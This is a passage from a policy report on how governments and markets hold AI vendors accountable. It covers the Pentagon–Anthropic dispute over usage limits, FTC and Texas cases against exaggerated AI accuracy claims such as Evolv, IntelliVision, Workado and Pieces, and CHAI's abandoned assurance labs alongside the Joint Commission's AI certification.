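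Nobody outside the transaction verifies any of this. OMB set no passing score and appointed no certifier, so an agency relies on the vendor's documents, its own tests if it runs any, and complaints from its staff. However, agencies must make compliance a material condition of the contract, so a vendor that lies about it could face a False Claims Act suit, as eClinicalWorks did. Under the executive order, a vendor that fails to comply can also be charged the cost of removing its model.

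Leading developers started measuring political bias before the memorandum came out. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic scored its Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 percent for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89 percent, with another Claude model as the main grader. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, using different criteria, and estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Within months of the president making neutrality a condition of sale, vendors had precise figures for it from tests they had designed themselves. This is roughly what economic theory's first prediction would suggest, though both companies had other reasons to care about political bias.

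In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, went further. It proposed a draft clause that would have required vendors to license their AI for any lawful government purpose and barred their products from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were already fighting over whether a vendor could restrict lawful government uses of its AI.

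### The Pentagon rejects a vendor's limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, including Anthropic. The company's Claude models were soon running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its two exceptions. When Hegseth's deadline of 27 February passed, he declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Congress had written the supply-chain powers mainly to keep out equipment that a foreign adversary might sabotage.

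Each side had a reasonable argument. The Pentagon said that it did not want to break the law, that the law and its own policies already governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. Unlike Anthropic, elected governments answer to voters. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could infer from data anyone can buy.

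In its first argument, Anthropic warned that its own product was not good enough for something the customer might want to do with it. Vendors seldom volunteer this kind of safety claim, and it is more credible because Anthropic stood to lose a large contract by insisting on it. The refusal may also have had commercial value by adding to the company's reputation for safety. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks, and said that it contained comparable limits while permitting all lawful uses.

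Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had based it on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

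The government feared that a company with strong views about how the military should behave might alter or disable a model during an operation. Anthropic said in court filings that it could not do this once Claude was running on the military's own classified systems. Whoever is right about Claude, the worry is reasonable and applies to many AI products, including the sepsis alerts in hospitals' electronic health records. A vendor that hosts its model can change it overnight, and vendors also use this ability to correct faults.

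But the Pentagon did much more than it needed to protect itself from sudden changes to the model. A buyer with only that concern could ask for a fixed version, notice of every update and the right to test it first, much as M-25-22 recommends for civilian agencies. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract. By using the designation, it warned every other vendor that a limit on use, even one offered as a safety measure, could lose it more than the sale.

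### When a powerful buyer sets the definition

In each of these cases the government could decide what counted as acceptable because several suppliers wanted the work and no single one could change the terms by refusing them. The 66 applications to WISeR and OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon both show this. Private health insurers have some of the same leverage over small software companies, but probably much less over a large one that sells to all their competitors.

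The government had the power to set terms, and it was strict about some things and lenient about others. CMS set and enforced a 72-hour limit, but inaccurate decisions could cost a vendor at most a tenth of its pay. OMB insisted on political neutrality but left the proof mostly to vendors. The Pentagon demanded control over its tools and wanted fewer of the vendor's safety limits, though it would say that such limits belong in its own rules on weapons.

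Vendors' commercial interests can't explain most of this. No evidence has emerged that the companies in WISeR wrote the payment formula, and Anthropic didn't want the terms it was offered. The buyers had their own aims, which were to save money, satisfy the president and keep control of military decisions. They were strictest where a failure would embarrass or obstruct them. When a patient is wrongly refused an injection, the patient suffers most of the harm and Medicare records a saving.

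The high-impact rules in M-25-21 are a partial exception, because they require agencies to test systems for the public's benefit. Writing them placed little burden on OMB because it doesn't run the programmes that must follow them. This suggests one reason a separate regulator, or an auditor like Ontario's, may set a stricter standard than even a well-intentioned buyer.

CMS could also change what its vendors earn from refusals. It could pay the same modest fee for every correct decision, whether approval or refusal, and let auditors reclaim several times the fee for each wrong one. If the fee were $60, the penalty were $600, and auditors checked one decision in ten, a vendor would lose on average as much from a wrong refusal as it had earned. Vendors would then have less reason to look for waste, and CMS would have to decide how much of its expected savings it was willing to give up.

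## Enforcement against false AI claims

CMS and Ontario could have demanded proof before choosing their vendors. The FTC can demand evidence for claims made by almost any company that advertises AI in the United States, because federal law treats a factual claim made without evidence as deceptive. Since September 2024 the FTC has used this power against a maker of weapons scanners, a facial recognition company and a company that claimed to detect AI-written text, none of which had to pay anything.

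### The legal test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), the FTC must identify a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it would probably affect the decision to buy. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled.

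A seller must also have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, when it makes the claim. Suppose a vendor advertises its AI scribe as 99 percent accurate before anybody has tested it, and a test a year later confirms the figure. The vendor still broke the law during that year because it had no evidence for the claim.

FTC orders define what counts as evidence. In the weapons scanner case, the order proposed in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) would require objective tests or studies by qualified people, using methods that professionals accept as reliable. The company would also have to weigh them against "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so a vendor under such an order couldn't rely on its best test result and ignore the others.

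The law protects institutions as well as individuals. The FTC often treats a business as a consumer when it buys something, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A hospital's technology chief may see through a vague promise about encryption that would fool a patient, but is no better able than the patient to tell how often an AI scribe hallucinates. A warning deep in the contract usually doesn't make up for a misleading headline.

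A hospital can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It can complain to the FTC and wait, or sue under its contract or state law.

### Evolv: weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies makes walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to look for concealed weapons. Schools made up half its business, and more than 800 of them had its scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

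In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. At that rate, a school of 1,000 would have to search 500 students every morning, which would eliminate the promised savings on staff. Evolv had advertised the benefits of both high and low sensitivity, but raising the sensitivity to miss fewer weapons causes more false alarms. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they set the threshold on a sepsis alert.

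In a 2021 test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58 percent of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. Evolv insisted that its product was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. The FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" in its complaint, which EFF quotes, since the scanners detect only metal.

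The second charge concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) recounts the FTC's allegations that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. This should worry anyone who relies on outside assessments, because a careful school that asked for independent evidence could have received this report and felt reassured.

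Evolv settled in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results without adequate evidence. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, but no refund for the time they had already used the scanners.

This right covered only schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded any school that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. The exclusions make some sense, because a school that tried the product and bought more was presumably not relying on advertising alone. But a month's pilot mostly reveals false alarms. Few pupils bring weapons to school, so staff won't find out what the scanner misses unless they carry test weapons through it.

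The dates also excluded later customers. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv in 2024, while the FTC was investigating.

The FTC couldn't have got money from Evolv through this route. As Ferguson explains, the provision it used allows a court to stop a practice but not to order repayment, as the Supreme Court unanimously decided in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought even the right to cancel went beyond the FTC's powers. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, supported it but put it at "the very edge" of those powers.

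### IntelliVision: "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, large integrators (companies that build systems from other firms' parts) and other large customers. The FTC's *Complaint* lists claims that IntelliVision made on its website at various times from late 2018 to early 2024. The company said its software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on "millions of faces" and could not be fooled by a photo or video. In presentations to trade customers, it also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

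IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. It had also submitted its algorithms several times to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that publishes comparisons of facial recognition software. NIST found that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of them ranked in the top 100 for avoiding one basic error, failing to match two pictures of the same person.

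Those results were on a public website, and IntelliVision's customers included companies with engineers. Grossman's theory of disclosure would predict that a false claim this easy to check wouldn't last long. This one lasted for years, so even technically capable buyers may not check a claim when checking is easy.

Ferguson supported the case but had a reservation about the word "bias". In a statement printed with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), he argued that unequal error rates are only one possible definition, and that others might depend on, for example, the developer's intentions. But IntelliVision hadn't said which definition it meant, so it had to be able to prove its claim under every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

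This reasoning could matter beyond facial recognition. By Ferguson's argument, a vendor could not advertise a scribe to hospitals as "unbiased" if it was unbiased only in OMB's political sense, unless the vendor made that narrower meaning clear or proved that the scribe worked equally well for different groups of patients.

The FTC's order against IntelliVision, made final in January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing. The company must keep records of the tests, including how many people were in the images and any information about skin tone. The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment.

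### Workado: 98 percent, 74.5 percent and 53 percent

Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of a tool that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3 percent accuracy. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers rather than large institutions, but the case is the clearest example of a genuine test result becoming a false claim.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a model that undergraduates in Norway had built for a thesis on detecting AI-written academic text and had posted online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3 percent figure came from the students' test on academic text. Workado applied that figure to blog posts, marketing copy, and text from other AI systems such as Claude, without running any tests of its own.

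The students had also tested non-academic writing. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text was 74.5 percent, and the model recognised non-academic AI text only 53.2 percent of the time.

The FTC announced the case by saying the tool's accuracy on general content was "just 53 percent" and that it "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh, because the 53 percent is the tool's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that it caught. If the 74.5 percent came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool must have recognised about 96 percent of the human ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), compared with half for a coin toss. Workado's claim was still badly wrong for the people it was selling to, but the FTC had also simplified a test result.

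A vendor that cites its language model's score on a medical exam as evidence about its scribe makes the same mistake, even if the score is genuine.

The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence for its claims, preserve its test data and email its subscribers about the settlement. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's tool. The FTC refused, replying in letters published with its *Decision and Order* that requiring Workado to have evidence for its claims was enough.

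The final order also requires less disclosure than the FTC had told the public to expect. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision but doesn't contain one. Workado must keep its evidence for the FTC, but customers have no right to see it.

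### Pieces: one severe hallucination in 100,000

The case closest to a hospital's concerns involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General.

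In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and that it might have broken the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The charge is weaker than it may sound because it doesn't include an estimate of the true rate.

Pieces' advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 was ambitious. In the Davis study, about 1 draft note in 40 contained a hallucination that posed a serious risk. The comparison is rough because Pieces summarised written records while the Davis scribe worked from speech, and the company and the study defined serious errors differently. A company could reach 1 in 100,000 by defining "severe" very narrowly, or by counting only errors that remained after a person had checked the summary.

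Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If its claimed rate of severe hallucinations was per summary, that implied up to 54 of them. A single hospital would have struggled to confirm the rate, since it would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination.

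The agreement therefore focuses on definitions. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. It must also warn customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover. A good model card would have given hospitals some of this information.

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid no fine. The agreement lasts five years, and the company can ask the state to end it after one. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its hallucination rate was accurate. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court decided who was right, so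 the case doesn't establish that the hospitals received a worse product than promised.

### Which claims and buyers enforcement reaches

DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims from 2024 to May 2026 but did not list them. The table below covers 12 AI cases that the FTC announced or filed from September 2024 and may differ slightly from DLA Piper's selection. For two of the income cases, Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) describes the claims but not the sums.

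| Company and year | Type of claim | Buyers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Accuracy: a "robot lawyer" | Mostly individuals | $193,000 |
| Ascend Ecom, 2024 | Income | Individuals | Sum not given |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders, 2024 | Income | Individuals | Sum not given |
| FBA Machine, 2024 | Income | Individuals | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Rytr, 2024 | Other: a tool that could write fake reviews | Subscribers | None; FTC later set the order aside |
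| Evolv, 2024 | Safety: weapons detection | Schools, stadiums, hospitals | None |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | Accuracy and bias | Manufacturers, integrators | None |
| accessiBe, 2025 | Accuracy: making websites usable by disabled people | Website owners | $1 million |
| Click Profit, 2025 | Income | Individuals | Over $20 million in judgments |
| Workado, 2025 | Accuracy | Marketers, writers, students | None |
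| Air AI, 2025 | Income and performance | Small businesses | $18 million judgment |
| CMG and two partners, 2026 | Other: a listening tool that didn't exist | Small businesses | $930,000 |

The FTC clearly protects organisations. DLA Piper found that seven of the eight most recent cases in its count involved claims made to other businesses. But many of these businesses were small firms that hoped to make money. Air AI, for example, told entrepreneurs they could use its products to replace customer-service staff and earn tens of thousands of dollars within days or months. Only Evolv and IntelliVision made claims about safety, accuracy or bias mainly to large institutions. No case in the table centred on software for treating patients or deciding insurance claims.

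Three of the income cases produced judgments of more than $53 million on paper. But of the five companies that made safety or accuracy claims, only DoNotPay and accessiBe paid anything, about $1.2 million in total.

Much of this gap comes from the law. Sellers of business opportunities often break specific federal rules on telemarketing and earnings claims, and the FTC can sue them for money when they do. A vendor that exaggerates a scribe's accuracy usually breaks only Section 5. To force it to repay customers, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court. Companies sometimes agree to pay to settle, as CMG did, but they negotiate knowing how long those two cases would take.

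Complaints probably matter too. People who lose their savings on an online shop know it within months and complain to the government, whereas a hospital may never notice what its AI scribe leaves out. In the Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado cases, the FTC could point to failures in schools or to test results that others had published. Scribes have no equivalent of NIST's public rankings, and contracts like PointClickCare's stop customers from sharing their own results. The FTC could still ask a scribe vendor to substantiate its claims, but it would have less reason to do so.

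### The FTC changes course

The FTC brought the first eight cases in the table under its previous chair, Lina Khan. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier AI investigations and orders, and to try to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The most prominent case was Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive people, and the company had agreed to an order to stop offering a review-writing service. The FTC set that order aside on 22 December 2025, reasoning that the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone, or that it knew or should have known its customers would use the tool to break the law (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). According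 to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the FTC had reopened a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

The decision doesn't weaken the rule against misdescribing a product, which is the one that matters to hospitals. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product, while a hospital would usually complain that the vendor had misdescribed it. Ferguson had opposed the Rytr case from the start but voted for the cases against Evolv and IntelliVision. Still, vendors under an order have now seen that a new government can cancel such orders.

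Lawyers disagree about how much the FTC has retreated. Mondaq's article says the agency appears to have largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. DiResta describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC leaves the technology alone but still pursues false statements about it. Both descriptions fit part of the record. The FTC finished the Workado case under its new leadership, sued Air AI in August 2025 and announced the CMG settlement in May 2026. But Air AI's claims were largely about income, and CMG's tool allegedly didn't exist. In the table, Workado is the last case that was mainly about how accurately a working AI product performed.

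One part of the CMG case could help the many hospitals that get AI through an EHR company or another reseller. The FTC accused CMG's two partners of supplying the marketing material that CMG used to mislead its own customers. The same theory could apply to a developer that gives its reseller a false accuracy figure.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Both sitting commissioners approved it. Despite its name, the nine-page document is mainly about politics. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC argues that a company could be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers a model away from the truthful answers they expect, and it criticises Colorado's AI law, which it says might encourage this. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its aims, but not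 in fine print.

A less prominent part of the FTC's position may be more useful to hospitals. The FTC accepts that AI systems make mistakes and that a wrong answer is not in itself deceptive, but a company may break the law if it misrepresents how likely mistakes are. The Texas case against Pieces fits that description almost exactly. The same rule would apply to a scribe vendor that called its hallucinations "extremely rare" without having counted them.

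Comments on the FTC's proposed AI policy statement closed on 31 July. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The statement was still a proposal when DiResta reviewed it on 19 August. The substantiation rule applies whether or not the FTC adopts the statement.

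### What a vendor stands to lose

Suppose an exaggerated safety claim brings a vendor an extra $1 million of profit a year, and the FTC steps in after three years. If the FTC's order requires no payment, the vendor keeps the $3 million. Even an order to repay all of it would leave the vendor no worse off than if it had been honest, and most vendors could expect never to face such an order.

The real costs are somewhat higher. A company under investigation pays lawyers, and news coverage can hurt its standing with customers and investors. An order also makes a second offence much riskier, because each violation of Workado's order, for example, can cost up to $53,088. The orders should therefore deter companies that the FTC has already caught, but they do much less to deter a company writing its first marketing claims.

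A large judgment can also overstate what defendants will pay. The FTC suspended part of its $15.7 million judgment against FBA Machine because the defendants couldn't pay. This may be unavoidable when the money is gone, but a seller that has spent its profits has little to fear from a larger judgment.

Enforcement also comes late for the buyer. The earliest Evolv customers with a right to cancel had signed their contracts more than two and a half years before the order. After that long, a hospital might keep a disappointing AI scribe because of the cost of switching.

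Vendors could respond to these cases by testing their products or by claiming less, and the orders permit either. Workado had to tell its customers that it would make no more accuracy claims unless it could prove them, and it can comply for 20 years without running any tests. Pieces can avoid both the definitions and the auditor by advertising no metrics. A cautious lawyer might well advise a scribe company to replace "98 percent accurate" with "designed with safety in mind".

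Ferguson's argument about "bias" limits how much vagueness can protect a vendor, since the vendor must be able to prove every reasonable meaning of an ambiguous claim. The argument works best on words that suggest a measurement, such as "unbiased" or "reliable", and does little about a promise to take safety seriously, because the FTC can test almost nothing in it. Not all law firms recommend vagueness. Benesch tells clients to document the evidence for each claim and to use "precise, substantiated language". The published cases are too few and too recent to show which advice vendors have followed.

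It would be an improvement for vendors to say less if buyers treated silence as a warning. Grossman assumed that sellers could stay silent but not lie, and enforcement brings the market a little closer to that condition. A hospital can ask every scribe vendor for its severe error rate and the test behind it. If a vendor has advertised such a figure, the law already requires it to hold that evidence. If the vendor won't show it, the hospital can assume the worst without waiting for the FTC to act.

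## Industry coalitions and hospital accreditation

If every hospital has to ask every vendor for its error rates, agreeing on one set of questions would save both sides work. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, has written such a set. It also planned a national network of laboratories to test vendors' products, but dropped this in 2025. Senior federal officials have since accused it of trying to regulate its members' smaller rivals. Hospitals can earn a Joint Commission certificate in responsible AI use that builds on CHAI's work.

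### CHAI's members and money

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. CHAI relaunched as an independent nonprofit in March 2024 with Anderson as chief executive. Its early backers included large hospital systems such as Mayo Clinic and Stanford, and technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* (Fierce Healthcare) describes an agreement in which the founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, though it is unclear whether that was the amount for each system or the total. According to one start-up, some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Nobody has disclosed the terms. A young company with little cash may prefer this arrangement, but sharing revenue could give CHAI a stake in the company's sales,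 which would be awkward for an organisation that recommends companies to hospitals.

About 75 percent of CHAI's members come from industry, and about a quarter of those are start-ups, according to CHAI's *Who we are*. Start-ups therefore make up about 19 percent of the membership (0.75 × 0.25) and other companies about 56 percent. CHAI has 218 health systems among its nearly 3,000 member organisations. Its director of strategy and policy, Orr-Ewing (2025), calls the coalition "industry-led" in a slide presentation. Members choose the label "industry" for themselves, and it may well cover insurers such as UnitedHealth Group as well as vendors. The membership figures also don't show who makes the decisions, since one large company on the board may have more influence than a hundred start-ups in working groups.

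### The plan to test vendors' claims

Writing in the medical journal JAMA in late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs." These independent labs would test AI products against agreed standards before hospitals bought them, and model cards would show the results. Anderson wanted about 30 labs covering different regions and populations. One lab would not have been enough, given how much the Epic sepsis model's results varied between hospitals.

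CHAI published draft rules for certifying the labs in October 2024. According to Miliard's article *CHAI*, the coalition wrote them with the ANSI National Accreditation Board and based them on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories. Labs would have had to protect data and intellectual property and disclose any conflicts of interest with the developers whose products they tested.

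That same month, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay, how labs would disclose conflicts and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

Deciding who should pay for a test is difficult. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and 20 hospitals each value the result at $10,000. The test is worth running because the result is worth $200,000 to them together, but no hospital would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others. The vendor could pay, but that would be another issuer-pays arrangement. A disclosure rule would let buyers see the conflict of interest but would not remove it.

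Data and intellectual property were another difficulty, particularly if academic hospitals ran the labs. A hospital can't freely give its patient records to a vendor, and it may be developing AI that competes with the product it is testing. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje compared the whole idea to "building a sandcastle on the beach during a category five hurricane".

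In May 2025 CHAI announced a project that looked much like one of the planned labs. The company BeeKeeper AI would test different vendors' heart failure algorithms on anonymised records from two medical schools, inside a secure computing environment. This might ease the data problem, since vendors could have their models tested without receiving the records, but it did not settle who would pay for a national network.

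By then CHAI had given up on the network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-funded hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee just a handful of models. Anderson concluded that hospitals were more interested in help monitoring the AI they already had than in tests before buying. CHAI announced no change of direction until June 2025, and early that month Anderson was still telling members that the labs were "not dead".

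In place of the labs, CHAI endorsed companies it called assurance resource providers. Most of them help hospitals manage AI they have already installed. Signal1, for example, sells software that tracks a hospital's AI tools and can produce CHAI model cards. The companies agree to follow CHAI's standards and build its materials into their products. Signal1 signed a certification agreement in October 2025, but by February 2026 CHAI had told the companies to stop calling themselves certified. It now calls the scheme a Partner Program.

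Hospitals probably need monitoring software, but it can reveal that a scribe often leaves out symptoms only after the scribe is in use, and only if the hospital measures omissions. A lab could have warned the hospital before it signed the contract.

Vendors gained from the change because none of them had to face a shared test. This fits economic theory's prediction that vendors will accept rules about process more readily than the publication of their products' results. But no evidence has emerged that vendors asked CHAI to drop the labs, and Anderson's explanation is plausible because hospitals struggle to monitor their AI. Labs may also work better on a smaller scale. The American Heart Association has been developing one with the company Dandelion Health that would test only predictive AI for cardiovascular and related diseases.

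### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health start-ups, argued that CHAI would give large technology companies power over who could enter the market. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to groups like CHAI, saying that such groups did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance.

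This worry makes economic sense, because the same testing fee is a far greater burden for a start-up than for Microsoft. Large companies could also help write a test that suits their own products.

Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, made the accusation much more forcefully in October 2025. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, they wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its backers "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. shared the article and called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. Anderson replies that CHAI is neither a regulator nor "a gatekeeper", and that people mistake its interest in transparency for an ambition to become one.

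Two Biden administration officials, the head of ONC and a senior FDA official, sat on CHAI's board as nonvoting members. In September 2024 the deputy secretary of HHS announced that the government would launch a national network of labs, although Anderson said he didn't know what the announcement meant. In January 2025, days before the administration left office, HHS published an AI plan that cited the CHAI leaders' JAMA article and raised the possibility of new rules to support private testing. If such rules had followed, vendors might have had to meet a CHAI standard.

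But the rules did not follow, and the network never opened. Both officials left the board in July 2024, more than a year before O'Neill and Makary wrote their article. The article doesn't name any start-up that CHAI kept out of the market. Small companies also had a say in at least some of CHAI's work. CHAI (2024) credits 15 outside contributors to its model card, of whom four worked for Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle and another four for smaller AI companies. The evidence that CHAI could have become a barrier to start-ups is much stronger than the evidence that it was one.

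The critics had their own interests too. A16z had invested in companies that might have had to pay for tests. O'Neill and Makary were promoting their administration's lighter approach to AI regulation, and they spent much of their article attacking the previous administration. They reasonably asked why a government would leave rules to the companies that profit from them. Yet two months later their own department proposed abolishing the federal model card, a proposal that makes private templates like CHAI's more important to hospitals.

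The argument was mostly about whether large vendors would gain at the expense of small ones. But hospitals could not check the claims of either, and the end of the labs did not help them.

### What the Joint Commission examines

CHAI had more success in setting standards for hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI published high-level guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. CHAI followed it with eight detailed playbooks on subjects such as risk assessment and managing outside suppliers. More than 100 health care organisations contributed to the playbooks. Pennic (2026), in *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*, reported their release on 27 May 2026. The Joint Commission launched its certification the following week.

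The programme is voluntary. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any health care organisation can apply, even one the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, and that the playbooks provide a framework for qualifying. The standards cover five areas, and the 2025 guidance shows what each might involve.

| Area | What a hospital should do | What the guidance leaves open |
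|---|---|---|
| Governance | Write AI policies, put someone with technical expertise in charge and report regularly to the board | Who sits on the AI committee |
| Data management | Encrypt patient data, control access and limit how vendors use exported data | Whether contracts include a right to audit the vendor |
| Risk and bias | Ask vendors about known risks and biases, and check for bias locally | How large a difference between groups is acceptable |
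| Monitoring | Test AI tools regularly, with more frequent checks on riskier ones | Minimum accuracy and sample size |
| Transparency and training | Tell patients about AI "when appropriate" and train staff for their roles | When telling patients is appropriate |

Hackensack Meridian Health, the first system to earn the certificate, says the Joint Commission evaluated its governance, privacy safeguards, processes for reducing risk and bias, monitoring, patient education and staff training. A surveyor can check most of this by reading policies and interviewing staff. The Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025), written for a related programme, includes a template agenda, time for the reviewer to prepare a report, and an exit conference. An AI review probably takes a similar form. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman confirms that the AI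 programme assesses a hospital's governance, not individual AI products or their uses.

Judging the hospital makes sense because a hospital that monitors its tools can learn how they perform on its own patients, which a product certificate can't show. The guidance also recommends that hospitals ask vendors some demanding questions, including whether they will validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. But it doesn't advise hospitals to reject a vendor that refuses.

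The advice on monitoring could mislead a hospital with an AI scribe. It recommends frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, but allows periodic checks for those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks." A scribe is a documentation tool, yet its hallucinations can put patients at serious risk, as the Davis drafts showed. A careful hospital might still classify its scribe as high-risk, because the guidance also suggests considering what could go wrong if a tool performs badly.

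Hospitals should also have a way to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body that can share the lessons. The Joint Commission and CHAI want this to stay voluntary, partly to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation. Hiding the hospital's identity should encourage honest reports. But the guidance does not specify that a shared report should name the product, and without the name, another hospital using the same AI scribe would not know the warning applied to it.

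Before the launch, the Joint Commission planned to offer the certificate to the more than 22,000 organisations it accredits or certifies, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*. Hackensack earned the first certificate in July 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether certified hospitals catch more of their AI's mistakes.

### Does CHAI's model card favour vendors?

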